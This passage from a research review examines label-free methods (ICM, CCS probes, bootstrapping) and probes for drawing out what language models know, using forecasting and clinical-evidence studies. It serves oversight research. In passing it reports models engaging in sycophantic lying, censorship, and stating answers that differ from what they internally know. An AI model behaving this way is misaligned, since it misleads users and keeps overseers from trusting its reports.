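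3. Show the model the other labelled examples and give the new one whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U*, keep it with a probability that shrinks over time. With the researchers' settings, a change that lowers *U* by 2 has an 82% chance of surviving at the first step and a 21% chance at the thousandth.
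6. Repeat, revising earlier labels where necessary, then fine-tune the model on the result or use it as worked examples.

For example, one claim might be that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labelling both claims true and their reverses false is logically consistent, and so is the opposite labelling. But the model can predict the first set of labels more easily because they fit what it has learned about harmlessness. The CCS loss does not include a preference for the more predictable labels.

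The table shows the accuracy with labels from three sources, and that of a CCS probe:

| Task | What counted as right | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | the final answer, plus steps checked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | the benchmark's answer key | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
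| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | a majority vote of four people | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | what the authors said about themselves | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

The reference labels were the correct ones except on Alpaca, where each training label came from one person.

#### What stood in for truth

Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe some of their tasks as crisp and others as fuzzy, and Alpaca is the main fuzzy one. On Alpaca, ICM predicted the vote of four people better than training on one person's labels did. This is good evidence that the model has learned what people tend to prefer, but it doesn't show that the preferred replies were better, because a perfect human simulator, in ARC's terms, would get a perfect score on this task. For example, one prompt in the dataset asks for a sudoku puzzle, and one reply says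 that a puzzle is attached when there is none. If three of the four people had believed that reply, a method would have been marked correct for choosing it.

The researchers also used ICM to help train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with ICM, trained a *reward model* (a model that scores replies) on these labels, and trained the assistant to earn high scores. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained on high-quality human labels, though it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. But another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, did the grading, so this result measures agreement with Anthropic's own idea of a good reply.

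The blog posts are better evidence that elicitation can go beyond what people can judge. Five human annotators averaged 60% accuracy, while ICM reached about 80%, and the answer key didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the posts. However, the question has a definite answer, so the task is hard for people but not open-ended.

ICM failed on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because this rule is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. The method can elicit only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

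### Simpler techniques and why they work

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which components of ICM matter. On Alpaca, a single worked example with a random label brought accuracy within 1 percentage point of that achieved with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct ones, and two rounds of bootstrapping improved on the random-label result. Fine-tuning a model on its own first answers, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for both tasks, but not for TruthfulQA.

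Much of ICM's success therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer the task calls for. A model without assistant training may continue a question in many ways, and a few examples lead it to judge the claim, even if their labels are wrong. The low accuracy without examples was also partly a formatting problem, because the prompts in the original study ended in a stray space, which made Llama models more likely to continue with a number than with "True" or "False". On the blog posts, asking the model directly gave about 75% accuracy, compared with about 65% in the original study, leaving little room for any method to improve.

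Correct labels also kept their advantage on larger training sets. With more than ten times as much data, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM on the larger sets, and they had trouble reproducing it even on small ones. With the original code and settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples, and nobody would know when to stop without an answer key.

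The TruthfulQA result would be the most relevant to open-ended questions, because the benchmark's questions invite common misconceptions and a method that merely found popular beliefs should do badly. But the rule for detecting contradictions used the answer key. Two answers to the same question could share a label only if the key gave them the same label. If one answer was obviously false, the rule could reveal that others were false too. Shrivastava and colleagues think that this leak may account for part of ICM's 90.9% accuracy, so that figure isn't reliable evidence that the method can overcome a misconception.

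*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why ICM, bootstrapping and related methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, and relates the most coherent answers to those that take the least information to describe, given what the model learned in pretraining. True answers can score well because a single rule, "mark what is true", covers all of them, but "mark what most people believe" is also a single rule. Where the two rules give different answers, the more coherent set is the one the model can predict more easily.

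### Forecasts: answers that arrive later

Some questions have no answer when the model receives them but get one later. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about the news, such as where a court hearing would take place, and usually included relevant articles in the prompt. The models gave an answer and a confidence level, and another language model checked the answer against the outcome. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each forecast would be right.

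Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which was trained for forecasting. It was overconfident. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. But the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756, compared with 0.758 for the stated confidence).

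This model's hidden knowledge is therefore mostly the right scale for its confidence. Qwen3-0.6B's misplaced threshold on the logic task was a similar problem. Correcting the scale of the stated confidence might work as well as a probe. In a related test on competition mathematics, such a correction left a gap of 0.125 for one model, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe was better at ranking.

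Two other models provide stronger evidence. The middle columns show AUROCs, and the last shows the probe's advantage after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning had already revealed the answer or the confidence:

| Model | Stated confidence | Probe | Advantage without leaks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |

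Only GLM-4.5-Air has a clear advantage, measured against the confidence the model wrote down. The gap might have been smaller if measured against the probabilities of its answer words.

On forecasting questions, a probe could also do well by detecting whether an article in the prompt contains the answer. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when one did, and 26% to 33% when none did. This shortcut would explain why probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model started reasoning. Researchers should therefore test a probe separately on questions whose articles don't contain the answer.

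The probes predicted whether a forecast was right, which doesn't show that the model had a better answer that it didn't give. Sarfati and colleagues tested for this in a larger Eternis model by making it answer immediately and examining its most probable answers. When the top answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the others. They call these errors "genuine ignorance".

The activations contained some information missing from the written reasoning. The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompt, and in 460 cases the stated probability changed by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

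*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict people's political preferences in six national elections. Across seven models and more than 24 million combinations of settings, probes were sometimes more effective than the models' outputs. To apply that result to a future election, a researcher would need to know in advance which settings favour the probe.

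A single outcome is also an imperfect answer key for a judgment, because it can't show whether a forecast was sound. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been the best possible one. Thousands of outcomes, however, can show whether a model's confidence is reliable overall.

### Clinical evidence: grades from experts and algorithms

Only experts can judge some medical questions, such as how strong the evidence for a treatment is. Official panels grade this evidence, so researchers can compare a model's judgment with theirs. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) collected 45,134 medical claims from six public sources and put 20,611 of them on a scale of "high", "moderate", "low" and "very low". The study covered 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

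Linear probes predicted these grades with a median AUROC of 0.718. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, they were right 22% of the time, compared with 47% for the probes. There are several reasons to doubt that this gap reflects as much hidden knowledge as it seems to.

The wording of the claims explains the probes' success. A classifier that used only word and character frequencies had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than that of any probe. Adding activations made the classifier worse in every model. By Garg's measure, the median probe recovered −34% of the headroom between the classifier's AUROC and the ceiling of 1.

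The accuracy figures are also misleading because the grades are unbalanced. In the test set, 1,501 of the 3,093 claims had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical probe. The correlation between predicted and actual grades is a fairer measure, and it was 0.34 for the probes and about zero for the stated grades. The probes therefore did detect something that the stated grades didn't reflect, even if it was mostly vocabulary.

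Few of the grades came from panels of experts. An automatic system scored the quality of 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims, each of which reported the findings of a single trial. Tayebi Arasteh divided these trials by rank into three bands, labelled "moderate", "low" and "very low". A model that saw only a one-sentence finding could not determine how well the researchers had run the trial or where the boundaries between bands lay. Its wrong answers may therefore reflect missing information or an arbitrary scale.

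Most of the labels came from three grading systems. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two systems and tested them on the third, the AUROC fell to 0.520, about the same as with shuffled labels. A probe that had learned to detect the strength of evidence should have kept some of its accuracy. Experts' grades come with the experts' vocabulary, and a probe can learn the vocabulary alone. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about expert-graded domains than as evidence of hidden knowledge in them.

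### Three reasons for failure

When a method gives a bad answer to an open-ended question, there may be no fact to know, the model may not know the fact, or a more prominent belief about what people think may outweigh it. These call for different responses, and toy domains such as sums and logic puzzles can reproduce them to different degrees:

| Reason | Example | How to recognize it | Can a toy domain reproduce it? |
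|---|---|---|---|
| No fact to know | whether the law should restrict gun ownership | Informed people disagree because their values differ. | only the lack of an answer |
| A fact the model doesn't know | where a future court hearing will take place | Even probes trained with correct labels fail. | yes |
| A fact outweighed by a belief about what people think | a wrong solution that a professor supports | A probe trained with labels succeeds and label-free methods fail. | partly |

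Cases where the model doesn't know the answer are the easiest to reproduce. Researchers can ask for sums too long for the model to work out, or for facts about an invented bus that only another copy of the model has learned. They can then check whether a method's confidence falls when the model has no answer. Forecasting questions allow the same check under more realistic conditions.

A toy domain can also include questions without a determinate answer, such as a logic puzzle whose premises leave the conclusion open. The correct answer is then "unknown", and anyone can prove it. A question about gun ownership is different because the model has learned many confident answers to it from people who disagree. Bootstrapping failed on the political claims because it settled on one side's answers and applied them consistently, not because the claims lacked an answer. A puzzle about lempuses and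 tumpuses has no opposing sides, so success on it is weak evidence that a method will avoid favoring one side in politics.

Prominent beliefs are the most important case for an overseer, because there the model has the right answer and the method misses it. Adding a professor's opinion to a mathematics problem reproduces the basic conflict, and the exact answer key shows whether the method recovered the correct answer or the professor's. But the cue is artificial because it appears in the prompt, where a researcher can see and remove it, whereas the model learns widespread misconceptions in pretraining. The professor is also right only half the time, while real human beliefs are right much more often. A method that follows human beliefs can therefore score well on almost any test set and still fail on questions where people are wrong.

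Toy domains also leave out tendencies that come from a model's training rather than from a cue in the prompt, such as sycophantic lying or the censorship in the Qwen3 models.

A better test of prominent beliefs would use questions that people once got wrong and can now answer. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 standard medical practices that trials later showed to be ineffective or harmful. They can't serve as a test as they stand. Among the claims graded "high", every false one is a reversed practice and every true one comes from a different source, so the writing style reveals the label. Researchers would need to rewrite the reversed practices together with practices that survived similar trials. They would also need a model that had learned both the trial results and the older, more common advice.
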